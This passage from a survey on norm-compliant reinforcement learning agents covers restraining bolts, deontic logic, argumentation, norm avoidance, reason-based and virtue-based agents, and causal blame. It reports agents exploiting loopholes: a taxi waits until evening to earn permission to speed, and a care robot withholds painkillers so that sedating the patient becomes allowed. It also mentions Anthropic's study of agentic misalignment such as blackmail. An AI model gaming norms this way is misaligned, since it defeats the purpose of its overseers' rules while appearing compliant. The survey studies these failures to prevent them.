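Neufeld tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, where eating ghosts again stands in for wrongdoing. This time the ban on eating them follows from more abstract norms. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.

The first maze was a grid of five cells by three with 11 food pellets and one ghost, which moved at random. The scoring was the same as in the Pac-Man experiment of Noothigattu and colleagues, with 200 points for eating the ghost. Neufeld trained each agent for 9,000 games and tested it on 1,000. One agent learned only from the score, and two others also learned from the supervisor's penalties, one with a weighted sum and one with strict priority. These two ended up with identical results, so they share a row here:

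| Training | Filter during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Score and penalties | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Score only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Score and penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The penalties removed about five-sixths of the violations. The filter could eliminate nearly all of the rest, so a compliant action was almost always available, and the agent had probably failed to learn to take it. The filter alone stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play, because the agent's learned strategy depended on eating the ghost. With both methods, the few remaining violations happened when Pac-Man ate the pellet that makes the ghost edible and collided with the ghost at the same moment.

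A larger maze had two ghosts, one blue and one orange, both protected. It had too many states for the agent to store a value for each, so the agent estimated values from a few features of the scene. Trained on the score alone, the agent ate 1.67 ghosts per game. The filter reduced this to 0.043, penalties with a weighted sum to 0.034, and the two together to 0.021. The filter did slightly worse than the penalties, presumably because Pac-Man was sometimes trapped between two edible ghosts and had to eat one, whereas the penalised agent could learn to avoid some of these traps. With strict priority, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not break any norm.

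Neufeld then added a permission to eat the blue ghost. The penalised agent kept avoiding both ghosts. One of its features was the number of nearby ghosts of any colour, so it could not learn to treat them differently. When Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones. A correct set of norms is therefore not enough if the agent's features omit a distinction the norms depend on.

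### Restraining bolts

Many rules concern the order of events, for example "after a patient refuses, do not sedate until the patient consents". Temporal logic can express these rules because it adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) study a learning agent subject to a temporal-logic rule imposed by an authority. They call the rule a restraining bolt, after the device used to control robots in the Star Wars films. The agent and the authority describe the same world with different features. A care robot might track its position, battery and arm angle, while the hospital that imposes the rule tracks consent, refusal and sedation. The hospital can therefore write the rule without knowing how the robot represents the world. De Giacomo and colleagues show that, under general conditions,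 the agent can learn its task while conforming to the rule as far as possible.

Checking the rule about refusal requires remembering whether a refusal is in force. A two-state automaton, much like the reward machine for consent, can store this and register a violation if the robot gives a sedative while the refusal stands.

The original restraining bolts reward the agent for satisfying the rule. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) penalise violations instead. This seems to suit norms better, since a robot rewarded for asking for consent may keep asking. In their case studies, the revised bolts handle exceptions, temporal obligations and contrary-to-duty obligations.

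In the midnight visit example, suppose one bolt deducts 5 if the robot misses the visit, and another deducts a further 5 if it misses the visit and does not call the nurse. The robot loses nothing by visiting, 5 by missing the visit and calling, and 10 by missing it without calling, so it has a reason to call when it misses the visit. But if missing the visit frees it to earn a reward of 7 elsewhere, missing and calling is worth 7 − 5 = 2, so it will skip the visit every night. To prevent this, the first penalty has to exceed 7, which the designer may discover only by watching the robot.

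Designers of these bolts set the weights by trial and error, which makes it hard to rank one norm above another, and they have to retrain the agent when a norm changes. To address these problems, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, treats each norm as a separate objective and introduces ordered bolts. Ranking the norms would settle the midnight case without tuning, because no amount of other reward could compensate for the missed visit.

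### Reading "ought" off expected utility

A designer can also start from the reward and ask what it obliges the agent to do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) propose a logic for this, Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic, in *Formal Ethical Obligations In Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Makarova and Abbas (2025) explain and build on this logic in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

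The logic belongs to a family called stit, short for "sees to it that". It unrolls the MDP from its starting state into a tree in which every complete branch is a possible history with its own value. Choosing an action narrows the future to some of these branches. The action's expected value is the probability-weighted average of their values, assuming the best choices later on. An action is optimal if no other has a higher expected value. The agent ought to see to it that φ if φ is true when the agent acts optimally.

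Here φ is a statement about probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.85, the robot reaches the patient without first entering the isolation room". To check whether a policy satisfies φ, we fix the policy's action in every state. This turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has probabilities but no choices. Suppose that at each attempt the robot reaches the patient with probability 0.8, enters the isolation room with probability 0.1 and stays where it is with probability 0.1. The probability of success x satisfies x = 0.8 + 0.1x, so x ≈ 0.89, which is above 0.85, and the policy satisfies φ. If this policy is also optimal, the robot ought to see to it that φ.

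This kind of "ought" is derived from the agent's reward, so a bad reward produces bad obligations. When a patient is in pain but silent, a robot rewarded for relieving pain ought to sedate the patient, while a robot rewarded for quiet ought to leave the patient in pain. The logic also turns side effects into obligations. Sedation always causes grogginess, so a robot that ought to sedate the patient also ought to see to it that the patient is groggy the next morning.

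Makarova and Abbas separate the agent's mission from its obligations. They imagine a home care robot that has to help someone shower, prepare breakfast and remind them to take their medication. The quickest order may break the custom that breakfast follows the shower and medication follows breakfast. The mission reward favors speed, and a formula φ expresses the custom. In principle, φ describes what would be optimal under a second, moral reward. In practice, the designer supplies φ directly without having to specify that reward, so the algorithm doesn't use the derivation of "ought" from utility.

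The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest mission reward among those that satisfy φ:

1. Start with any policy that satisfies φ.
2. Calculate the probability of success from each state under the current policy.
3. In each state, discard the actions after which this probability would be below the threshold in φ.
4. Switch to the best remaining action if it increases the mission reward.
5. Repeat until a full pass through the states changes nothing.

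Makarova and Abbas prove that changing the action in any one state cannot improve the policy the method returns, but a policy that differs in several states may be better. In an example with four states, the method found the best policy, worth 71.05. In another with six, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best acceptable one was worth 78.71. Occasional random switches helped it move past such policies. In a test that required the agent to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, the method found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting.

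The proof also wrongly assumes that any switch that passes the test in step 3 leaves the whole policy acceptable. Suppose the robot must reach a patient with probability at least 0.5. The lift is broken half the time, and then the robot never arrives. When the lift works, the robot's usual route always succeeds, so its overall chance is 0.5. Another route from the lift earns more reward but succeeds only half the time. Measured from the lift door, this route meets the threshold, so the method adopts it, and the overall chance falls to 0.25. Recalculating the probability from the starting state before each switch would prevent this.

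### Advisers that argue about exceptions

The hospital and the patient's family may disagree about when an exception applies. Alcaraz's architecture, π-NoCCHIO, settles such disagreements through a debate between advisers. Each adviser is a small program that represents one stakeholder and has its own counts-as rules and arguments.

The debate uses a method from formal argumentation, in which some arguments attack others. The program accepts every argument that has no attackers and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. A norm is in force if the program accepts it.

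In Alcaraz's example, a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park. The norm is "do not stop on the road". The taxi company's adviser attacks the norm by arguing that the vehicle is a taxi and taxis have to pick people up. The police adviser attacks that argument by replying that there is a parking spot nearby. Nothing attacks the police argument, so the program accepts it, rejects the company's argument and restores the norm. The taxi has violated the norm and receives −1.

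The taxi learns separate values for reward and violations. Suppose it now has to collect a nearby customer where the limit is 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

It discards the first two actions and drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. The advisers are needed only during training, so the company does not have to install its confidential reasoning in every vehicle. After an accident, investigators could reconnect the advisers to find out which norms were in force. Somebody still has to write the arguments. To help with this, Alcaraz offers an algorithm that extracts exceptions to a known norm from records of behaviour.

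He tested the architecture on a grid of ten cells by ten. The taxi earned 100 points for delivering a passenger and lost 1 point per step, or half a point if it drove fast. It could collect one passenger from the road or another, at a cost of 5 points, from a parking spot. The norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Training took two million steps in the first two versions:

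| Version | What was different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | the basic task | 77 points out of a possible 79, no violations |
| Taxi-B | 50 points for a pickup, and no cost for time without a passenger | 140.5 points, the maximum, and no violations |
| Taxi-C | an operator sometimes cancelled the exception that allows speeding | the taxi obeyed the changed norm |
| Taxi-D | a short cut across the pavement | the strict agent avoided it; an agent with a tolerance of one violation took it |

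The taxi achieved its perfect result in Taxi-B by using a loophole. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and late taxis were allowed to speed. So instead of collecting its passenger promptly, the taxi waited until evening and then drove fast.

### Norm avoidance

Alcaraz calls it norm avoidance when an agent keeps to the letter of a norm but defeats its purpose, for example by bringing about an exception. People do this too. He mentions reports that some people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns to have a permitted reason for going out.

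The care robot that values quiet could do the same on a ward with the rule "sedate only patients in pain". Suppose a patient recovering from an operation is singing loudly, and a painkiller is due. If the robot gives the painkiller, the patient feels no pain and keeps singing. The rule then forbids sedation, and the robot scores 0. If the robot withholds the painkiller, the patient is soon in pain, and the rule permits sedation. The robot then sedates the patient, gaining 10 for quiet and losing 1 for sedating and 1 for grogginess, for a score of 8. It therefore withholds the painkiller and sedates the patient without breaking the rule.

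To describe such cases, Alcaraz separates complying with a norm from not violating it. In his terms, an exception defeats a norm. For each step, C is 0 if the agent complies with the norm and −1 if it does not, and D is −1 if an exception has defeated the norm and 0 if not. The violation signal is

V = min(0, C − D).

When the robot sedates the patient it has left in pain, C and D are both −1, so V is 0. An agent that learns only from V cannot tell this apart from keeping the rule.

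On Alcaraz's definition, a step is norm avoidant if an exception has defeated a norm, the agent does not comply with that norm, and the agent lacks an excuse. One excuse is that something other than the agent caused the exception and no compliant path leads to the agent's goal. The other is that the agent caused the exception while following a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force. As worded, the definition seems to require both excuses, but his examples make sense only if one is enough.

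He holds an agent responsible for an exception if some other available action would have made the exception less likely. If the patient will be in pain with probability 0.9 without the painkiller and 0.1 with it, a robot that withholds it is responsible. This definition is crude, because a robot would also be responsible if it chose a painkiller with a 0.11 chance of leaving the patient in pain over one with a 0.10 chance, even if the first had fewer side effects.

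Alcaraz proposes three remedies, each a lexicographic order over separately learned values:

| Remedy | Priorities, highest first |
|---|---|
| Lex | avoid violations; avoid non-compliance under exceptions the agent is responsible for; earn reward |
| Lex-C | the same first two; reach goals; comply even where an exception applies; earn reward |
| Lex-O | as Lex-C, but with an excuse for exceptions that arose on a compliant path to a goal |

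He compares them with an agent that only maximises reward, in six tiny environments without chance events. In the first two, a car may drive on the pavement only if the road is blocked. In the next two, a household's energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than its optimal amount from a global energy pool. It can draw too little on purpose, or it can share some of the energy with neighbours. In the last two, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, and it can make itself late by waiting for more passengers. The table shows which agents behaved as Alcaraz thinks they should:

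| Case | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road blocked, no other route | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Road blocked, longer route open | no | no | yes | yes |
| Energy system can draw too little on purpose | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Energy system can share with neighbours, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| Tram can wait, then speed | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tram can wait at a busy stop, then save time at the next | no | yes | yes | yes |
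| Total | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Where a method ranked two paths equally, Alcaraz counted the worse one, which makes the test demanding. But he built the cases from the same distinctions as the definition, so Lex-O's perfect total mainly shows that it implements his view. Unlike Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O need the designer to mark which steps reach a goal. In the fourth case, Lex and Lex-C share energy with the neighbours but then refuse to buy any. Alcaraz thinks buying is acceptable there, and says a designer who disagrees should prefer Lex-C.

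### Why labels are not enough

The label "in pain" is the same at the moment of sedation whether the surgeon's work or the robot's neglect caused the pain, so any penalty that depends only on the current labels treats both cases alike. A label for "withheld the painkiller" would help in this case, but the designer would have to foresee every way of producing an exception. Alcaraz's definition is more general because it compares what the agent did with what it could have done. That comparison depends on the probabilities of outcomes that never happened, and the agent must also remember the result until the exception matters.

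Establishing that the robot is responsible for the pain does not determine what it should do next. Under Lex, a robot that has withheld the painkiller is no longer allowed to sedate the patient, even if sedation has become the kindest option. Lex also gives the robot that values quiet no reason to provide the painkiller in the first place, because giving it and withholding it now both score 0. The ward would need a separate norm requiring the robot to give painkillers on time, and a contrary-to-duty obligation specifying what it must do when it fails to.

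The robot's reason for withholding the painkiller also matters. A robot that values relief might withhold the painkiller because it would react dangerously with another drug. The patient would still be in pain, and Lex would hold this robot responsible too. Lex-O would excuse the robot if the designer had marked avoiding the reaction as a goal. But Lex-O would also excuse a robot that withheld the same painkiller for the sake of quiet, because it checks whether the path leads to a legitimate goal, not whether the robot took the path for that goal. Likewise, the energy system in the fourth case may share with its neighbours only to buy cheap electricity. Alcaraz suggests studying agents' intentions as a next step.

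Several agents can also avoid a norm together, with each taking only some of the steps. If one robot withholds the painkiller and another sedates the patient, the first has not sedated anyone and the second is not responsible for the pain. Alcaraz's remedies apply to one agent at a time, so neither robot's behavior would count as wrong under them.

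## Giving the agent reasons and character traits

Rules can specify when a robot may sedate a patient, but a robot can follow them equally well whether it values quiet or the patient's relief. Some designers therefore want an agent to do the permissible thing for the right reason.

A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act. A patient's pain counts in favour of sedating her, and her refusal counts against it. A stronger reason can outweigh a weaker one without cancelling it, as the drowning child's need outweighed the dinner promise. Reasons in this sense are not motives, so the patient's pain is a reason to sedate her even for the robot whose motive is quiet.

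Lisa Dargasz, in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, gives a practical argument for building agents around reasons. Philosophers have not agreed on a correct moral theory, yet people make competent moral decisions by pointing to reasons. They can also use the same reasons to explain or criticise a decision.

### Default rules with priorities

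Dargasz's agent develops a design from *Acting for the Right Reasons* and stores its reasons as default rules, using a logic by the philosopher John Horty. A default rule X → φ makes the fact X a reason to do φ. In the world with the bridge, the delivery robot can learn two of them:

- δ₁: someone is on the bridge → do not push anyone into the water
- δ₂: someone is in the water → rescue them

A ranking settles conflicts, and δ₁ < δ₂ gives priority to the rescue. At each step the agent reads the labels of the current state and works out which obligations it cannot fulfil together. It then looks for a set containing exactly those rules that the facts trigger, that do not clash with the set's conclusions, and that no higher-ranked triggered rule defeats.

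Suppose someone is drowning and another person is blocking the bridge, which is the only way across. These facts trigger both rules. The set {δ₁, δ₂} fails because the two rules' conclusions conflict, and {δ₁} fails because δ₂ defeats δ₁. Only {δ₂} passes, so the robot must attempt the rescue. Without a ranking, {δ₁} and {δ₂} would both pass, and the robot would pick one at random. If the person on the bridge is out of the way, the rules don't conflict and both bind.

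The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a moral judge, who may be a person or a program. When the agent does wrong, the judge names the obligation it should have followed and the fact that was the reason for that obligation. The agent adds this as a rule and ranks it above every rule it was acting on. A robot that waits at the bridge while someone drowns would learn δ₂ this way and rank it above δ₁.

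This procedure can teach the robot a ranking that nobody intended. Suppose the robot knows only δ₁ and ignores a drowning person beside it while someone else stands on the bridge, out of its way. After the correction, it ranks rescuing above not pushing, even though it could have done both.

Disagreement between judges causes a worse problem. If a second judge objects to the pushing, the published algorithm adds the opposite ranking and keeps the old one. Each rule then defeats the other, so only the empty set of rules passes, and the robot continues its delivery. Further corrections in such a conflict have no effect, because the empty set contains no rules for the new one to outrank.

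### From obligations to movements

The agent treats the obligation not to push people as a constraint. A neural network estimates which moves would push someone, and the agent chooses whichever remaining move is best for its delivery, much as it would under a normative supervisor. The agent treats the obligation to rescue as a goal, so a separate network takes over the robot's movements until nobody is in the water. Dargasz rewarded this network only when nobody was left in the water, because a reward for each rescue could have taught it to push people in and pull them out again.

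She tested the agent on a grid of seven cells by seven. One person crosses the bridge, and another walks along the far shore and falls in at a fixed spot. A program acted as judge for 100 episodes and taught both rules, with rescue ranked higher. For comparison, she trained a second agent by the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, with one weighted reward for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. Each row below covers 1,000 episodes, and the agents delivered every package:

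| Agent and test | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based, original world | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Weighted reward, original world | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Reason-based, starting in the dilemma, 10% risk of drowning per step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| Reason-based, starting in the dilemma, 30% risk of drowning per step | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |

In the original world, the reason-based agent detected a conflict between its duties in 44 episodes, which matches the number of pushes. The other agent had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where people fall in, and it waited there. The reason-based agent often finished its delivery before anyone fell, so it had fewer people to rescue.

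Dargasz regards the second agent's success as overfitting, because a robot at a real river would not know how long someone can stay afloat. This seems right, but the last two rows do not show that training on rewards would do worse there. She could not run the rival method because it works only in worlds without chance events.

Dargasz also sees the reason-based agent's fixed priorities as an advantage, because a rise in the risk of drowning from 10% to 11% should not change whom it saves. But the agent ignores large changes in risk too, since its reasoning doesn't use probabilities. In the third row, waiting one step would have reduced the rescues to roughly 0.9 × 761 = 685. If one step was enough to clear the bridge, waiting would also have prevented nearly all of the 456 pushes. Dargasz acknowledges this limitation. Horty's logic has a version in which further reasons determine the priorities,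 but her agent uses the version in which they are fixed.

Delivering the package never counts as a reason. In another test, someone was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent took the shortest path to them, although a slightly longer path would have let it deliver the package on the way.

### Acting for a reason or passing a filter

Dargasz's further tests show that the agent can have a reason and still fail to act on it. In one world, a person permanently blocked the left of two bridges, and the agent learned to use the right one. Dargasz then moved the person to the right bridge. The agent still had the rule against pushing, but its guard network had learned to recognise the danger only on the left. The agent pushed the person 438 times in 1,000 episodes without detecting any conflict. When Dargasz moved the spot where people fall in, the agent rescued people in 99 of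 396 episodes until she trained a new rescue network.

Even when the networks work, the two kinds of obligation relate differently to the agent's reasons. The robot still pursues its delivery under the rule against pushing, but a filter removes some of its moves. Under the rescue rule, the fact that someone is in the water changes which policy controls the robot. If either that fact or the rule were absent, the robot would continue its delivery. The rescue case therefore comes closer to Davidson's view that a person acts for a reason only if the reason causes the action.

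On the hospital ward, if the rule about pain only permits sedation, the robot that values quiet could use that permission to sedate patients for quiet. If the rule instead hands control to a network trained solely to relieve pain, the robot's preference for quiet has no influence on the choice. The network could still have learned the wrong goal, for instance if every patient in pain during training was also calling out.

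*Acting for the Right Reasons* sets a lower standard. An action is internally justified if the reasons the agent has support it overall, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist support it overall. Neither kind of justification requires the agent to have acted because of those reasons. Dargasz accepts that artificial agents lack motives in the human sense, and describes her agent's willingness to do its duty as enforced.

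*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a later design by the same group that can enclose almost any agent, including a language model. A moral module derives the permitted types of action, the enclosed agent chooses among them, and a separate guard blocks violations. In the paper's example, a patient tells a therapy program that he plans to harm himself in a park, and the program does nothing because it has a rule to protect private data. A human adviser corrects it, and it learns a higher-ranked rule to report foreseeable harm.

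If the patient also asks it not to intervene, a rule about following patients' wishes conflicts with the rule about reporting. Neither rule outranks the other, so the moral module permits both actions and the enclosed agent chooses. An agent trained to please its patients might then stay silent to please them. The moral module can optionally pass its justification to the enclosed agent, which would let the agent learn why an action is wrong. Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with examples and leave its evaluation to later work.

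### Virtues as lasting dispositions

Another proposal is to train the agent's character. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that rules work poorly in ambiguous or changing situations and do not form lasting habits, while a single reward hides the trade-offs between values. They treat a virtue as a disposition of the whole policy that persists when incentives, partners or circumstances change. Their roadmap includes learning from imperfect role models, keeping a separate reward for each value, drawing on traditions such as Confucian and Daoist ethics, and using affinity-based reinforcement learning, which pulls a policy towards a trait during training.

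The method starts from a prior π₀, a list of how often a virtuous agent would take each action. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) suggests a prior for the computer game *Papers, Please* that favours honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5%. The player is an immigration officer who can take bribes to feed his family. The agent maximises

J = E[R] − λL,

where E[R] is the expected reward, L is the average squared difference between the agent's action frequencies and the prior, and λ sets the strength of the pull.

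Suppose the officer gets a reward of 0 for refusing a bribe and b for accepting it. If he refuses with probability p, then J = (1 − p)b − λ(p − 0.95)². This is largest at p = 0.95 − b/(2λ), as long as that value lies between 0 and 1. With λ at 5, he refuses 85% of bribes worth 1 and 55% of bribes worth 4, and he accepts every bribe worth 9.5 or more, a threshold that rises in proportion to λ.

*Exploring Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning for Designing Artificial Virtuous Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Vishwanath and Omlin, 2024) trained agents in a simplified version of the game. According to Ghasemi and Crowley, the frequency of honest actions rose with λ and approached the prior, whatever the probability of arrest.

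Ghasemi and Crowley want to measure a virtue by how well it persists through such changes. They propose an "incentive flip", in which vice starts to earn reward, and a "partner swap", in which the agent meets others who behave differently. They have not run either test. In the invented example, quadrupling the bribe lowers the officer's honesty from 85% to 55% once he has adapted to it. If training has already stopped, a change in the reward alone cannot alter the policy, so a fair test must let the agent keep learning or observe the new incentive.

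### What a frequency leaves out

In *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models* (2022), the prior does not depend on the state, and the penalty depends only on the agent's average behaviour. An officer with a prior of 95% honesty could therefore avoid any penalty by being honest with the 95 travellers out of 100 who offer him little and taking bribes from the five richest.

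Vishwanath and Omlin (2026), in *Fog of Love*, use a prior that does depend on the state. They adapt a board game in which two partners in a relationship repeatedly choose among three options. Each player has random targets for traits such as gentleness and sincerity, and both also need to become satisfied with the relationship. If an option would move a chosen trait towards its target, the prior gives that option a probability of 60%. The share of all targets reached depended on the preference built into both players:

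| Preference | Targets reached |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| All three options equally | 57% |
| Option 2, whatever it contains | 69% |
| Discipline | 58% |
| Gentleness | 63% |

The agents reached the target for their favoured trait 98% or 99% of the time. The overall improvement is weaker evidence about virtue, since a preference for all options equally achieved almost as much as one for discipline. A fixed preference for option 2 did best because partners who choose alike become more satisfied. The targets can also be negative, so an agent with an "affinity for gentleness" and a target of −3 learns to choose harsh options. The game also already rewards progress towards the targets, so the experiment does not test whether a trait survives when it is no longer rewarded.

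Action frequencies also don't show an agent's motive. An officer who refuses bribes for fear of arrest may refuse just as many as an honest one. A persistence test answers part of this objection, because the fearful officer would start taking bribes once the risk of arrest was gone. But an officer who still refuses may do so only because a penalty in training kept his refusal rate close to 95%, so the test can rule out fear of arrest without establishing his actual motive.

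Vishwanath and Omlin reply that artificial agents need only "functional morality", which concerns what a system perceives and how it acts. They also draw on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that virtues belong to particular practices, as strategic imagination belongs to chess. An agent could then excel at the virtues of its practice without an inner life like ours. They concede that current AI cannot reflect on whether it is using its virtues properly, and leave that reflection to its makers. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi‑agent tragedy of the commons*, also takes a functionalist view and treats virtues as dispositions.

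This reply works if the aim is reliable behaviour. It does not help predict what the agent will do when honesty and the trained frequency diverge, because that depends on what produces the behaviour. Ghasemi and Crowley raise a related doubt about whether any of these methods avoids reducing ethics to a single number. Affinity-based learning does not avoid this, because J is a single number.

### Anthropic's constitution

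The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude language models partly on explanations of why they should act in certain ways. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does contain. It describes good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with practical wisdom. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why certain behaviour is expected of them in order to judge well in new situations.

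Anthropic uses Claude's constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses, as Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. The constitution retains some absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Willison (2026) writes in *Claude’s new constitution* that a user had earlier extracted a document about Claude's values from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used that document in training.

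The main public evidence about the effect comes from Anthropic's own experiments, published in May 2026 as *Teaching Claude Why*. They concern "agentic misalignment", which is harmful behaviour, such as blackmail, by a model acting on its own. Anthropic found that some training lowered the measured rate of this behaviour without improving the results of separate automated audits. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others worked better, as did richer descriptions of its character. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced agentic misalignment to less than a third of its earlier rate, although this material did not resemble the tests.

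To check whether the improvement lasted, Anthropic gave models with different starting data further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The better-aligned models stayed better aligned throughout. This is some evidence of a stable disposition, but the test was mild because the new rewards did not favour misconduct. The results also do not establish that Claude acts for the reasons it has learned to give, since the robot that valued quiet also learned to report "relief".

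## Measuring whether the agent caused harm and deserves blame

People also judge an agent by what its action caused in the particular case, whatever its reasons were. Suppose the care robot sedates a patient who then struggles to breathe. To determine whether the sedative was the cause, the hospital needs to know what would have happened to this patient that night if the robot had waited. An MDP does not specify this, because its transition probabilities describe only what tends to follow sedation and what tends to follow waiting.

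Say that half of all patients struggle to breathe after sedation, and half also do so without it. Two causal models fit these figures:

| | Half of the patients | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | struggle either way | breathe well either way |
| Model 2 | struggle only if sedated | struggle only if not sedated |

Both models have the same transition probabilities, but in model 1 the patient would have struggled anyway, while in model 2 the robot harmed the patient. Records of outcomes cannot show which model is right, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the sedative on the same night.

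### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that define how each depends on others. Some variables, called exogenous, get their values from outside the model, and the equations determine the values of the rest. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are.

In the breathing case, let A be 1 if the robot sedates and 0 if it waits, and let D be 1 if the patient struggles to breathe and 0 if not. The exogenous variable U, the patient's constitution, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In model 1, D = U. In model 2, D is 1 exactly when A = U. To work out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, we infer U from what did happen, set A to its other value and recalculate D. A sedated patient who struggles must have U = 1 in either model. With A set to 0, D stays at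 1 in model 1 and drops to 0 in model 2.

A designer can rewrite any MDP as a causal model by making the next state a function of the current state, the action and a noise variable. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that many causal models usually fit the same transition probabilities but give different answers about what would have happened.

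### Actual causes

Checking whether an outcome would have happened without an action is the obvious test for causation, but it is not enough. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) shows this with a standard example. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy waits with his own rock, ready to throw it if she doesn't. Suzy's throw surely caused the bottle to shatter, even though Billy would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown.

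The Halpern–Pearl definition, named after Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, handles this case. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. If the event had been different, the outcome would not have happened, provided that we hold some set of other variables (possibly none) at their actual values.
3. The event has no superfluous parts. Dropping a lit cigarette can cause a fire, but "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" does not count as the cause.

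Billy throws if and only if Suzy does not, and the bottle shatters if either throws. Suzy throws, so Billy does not. If we remove Suzy's throw and let Billy respond, he throws and the bottle still shatters. But if we remove her throw while holding fixed that Billy does not throw, the bottle does not shatter, so her throw is an actual cause. In the same way, a robot that sedates a patient just before a nurse would have done so is a cause of the patient's grogginess.

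### Degree of blameworthiness

An agent can cause an outcome without deserving blame for it, for instance if nobody could have foreseen it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define blame by the probabilities before the act. For an act a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, let

δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′)).

This is how much more likely the act made the outcome. The degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

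δ × [N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))] / N,

where c is the cost of an act to the agent. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost counts as an excuse. The overall degree is the highest value over all alternatives. For example, if Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost can bring Bob's blame for Tom's death close to 0.

One of the two care robots sedates the patient for relief, and the other does it for quiet. Sedation makes grogginess certain and waiting rules it out, so δ is 1. Waiting is no greater a burden on the robot than sedating, so there is no excuse, and both robots have a degree of blame of 1 for the grogginess. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that this definition of blame ignores intention, and they define intention separately. Under their definition of blame, someone who diverts a trolley to save five people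 is fully blameworthy for the death of the one person it hits.

The robot is also partly to blame if it waits, because the patient stays in pain that sedation would have prevented. Sedating costs 1 more than waiting, so with N = 4 the robot's degree of blameworthiness for the pain is 1 × (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Each degree measures blame for only one outcome, so the robot can't decide whether to sedate by comparing 1 with 0.75. Someone still has to decide how bad pain is compared with grogginess.

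The probabilities used to assess blame need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning about heart patients. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities the doctor should have had. To judge a robot the same way, somebody has to decide which probabilities it should have had.

Blame is also difficult to measure in groups. Suppose that fish stocks collapse if more than two of ten fishermen fish freely, and each is certain that the other nine will. None of them can change the result alone, so each has a degree of blameworthiness of 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the group as a single agent, which has a degree of 1 because it could have prevented the collapse, and then dividing the blame among its members. They leave the method of division to further research.

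### Counterfactual harm

This measure of blame needs only the probability of the outcome under each act. In the breathing case, δ is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in both models, even though the robot harms patients in model 2. That seems fair as a verdict on a robot that could not tell the patients apart, but it hides the harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a measure that compares outcomes within each patient. In their example, a disease kills half of those who go untreated, and there are two treatments:

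| | Effect | Patients who survive | Patients who die but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | cures 60%, does nothing for 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | cures 80%, kills 20% | 80% | 10% |

The last column comes from a causal model with three independent traits. Half of the patients would recover on their own, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Therefore, in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of cases, treatment 2 kills someone who would have recovered without it.

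Harm, on this definition, is the expected value of

max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility),

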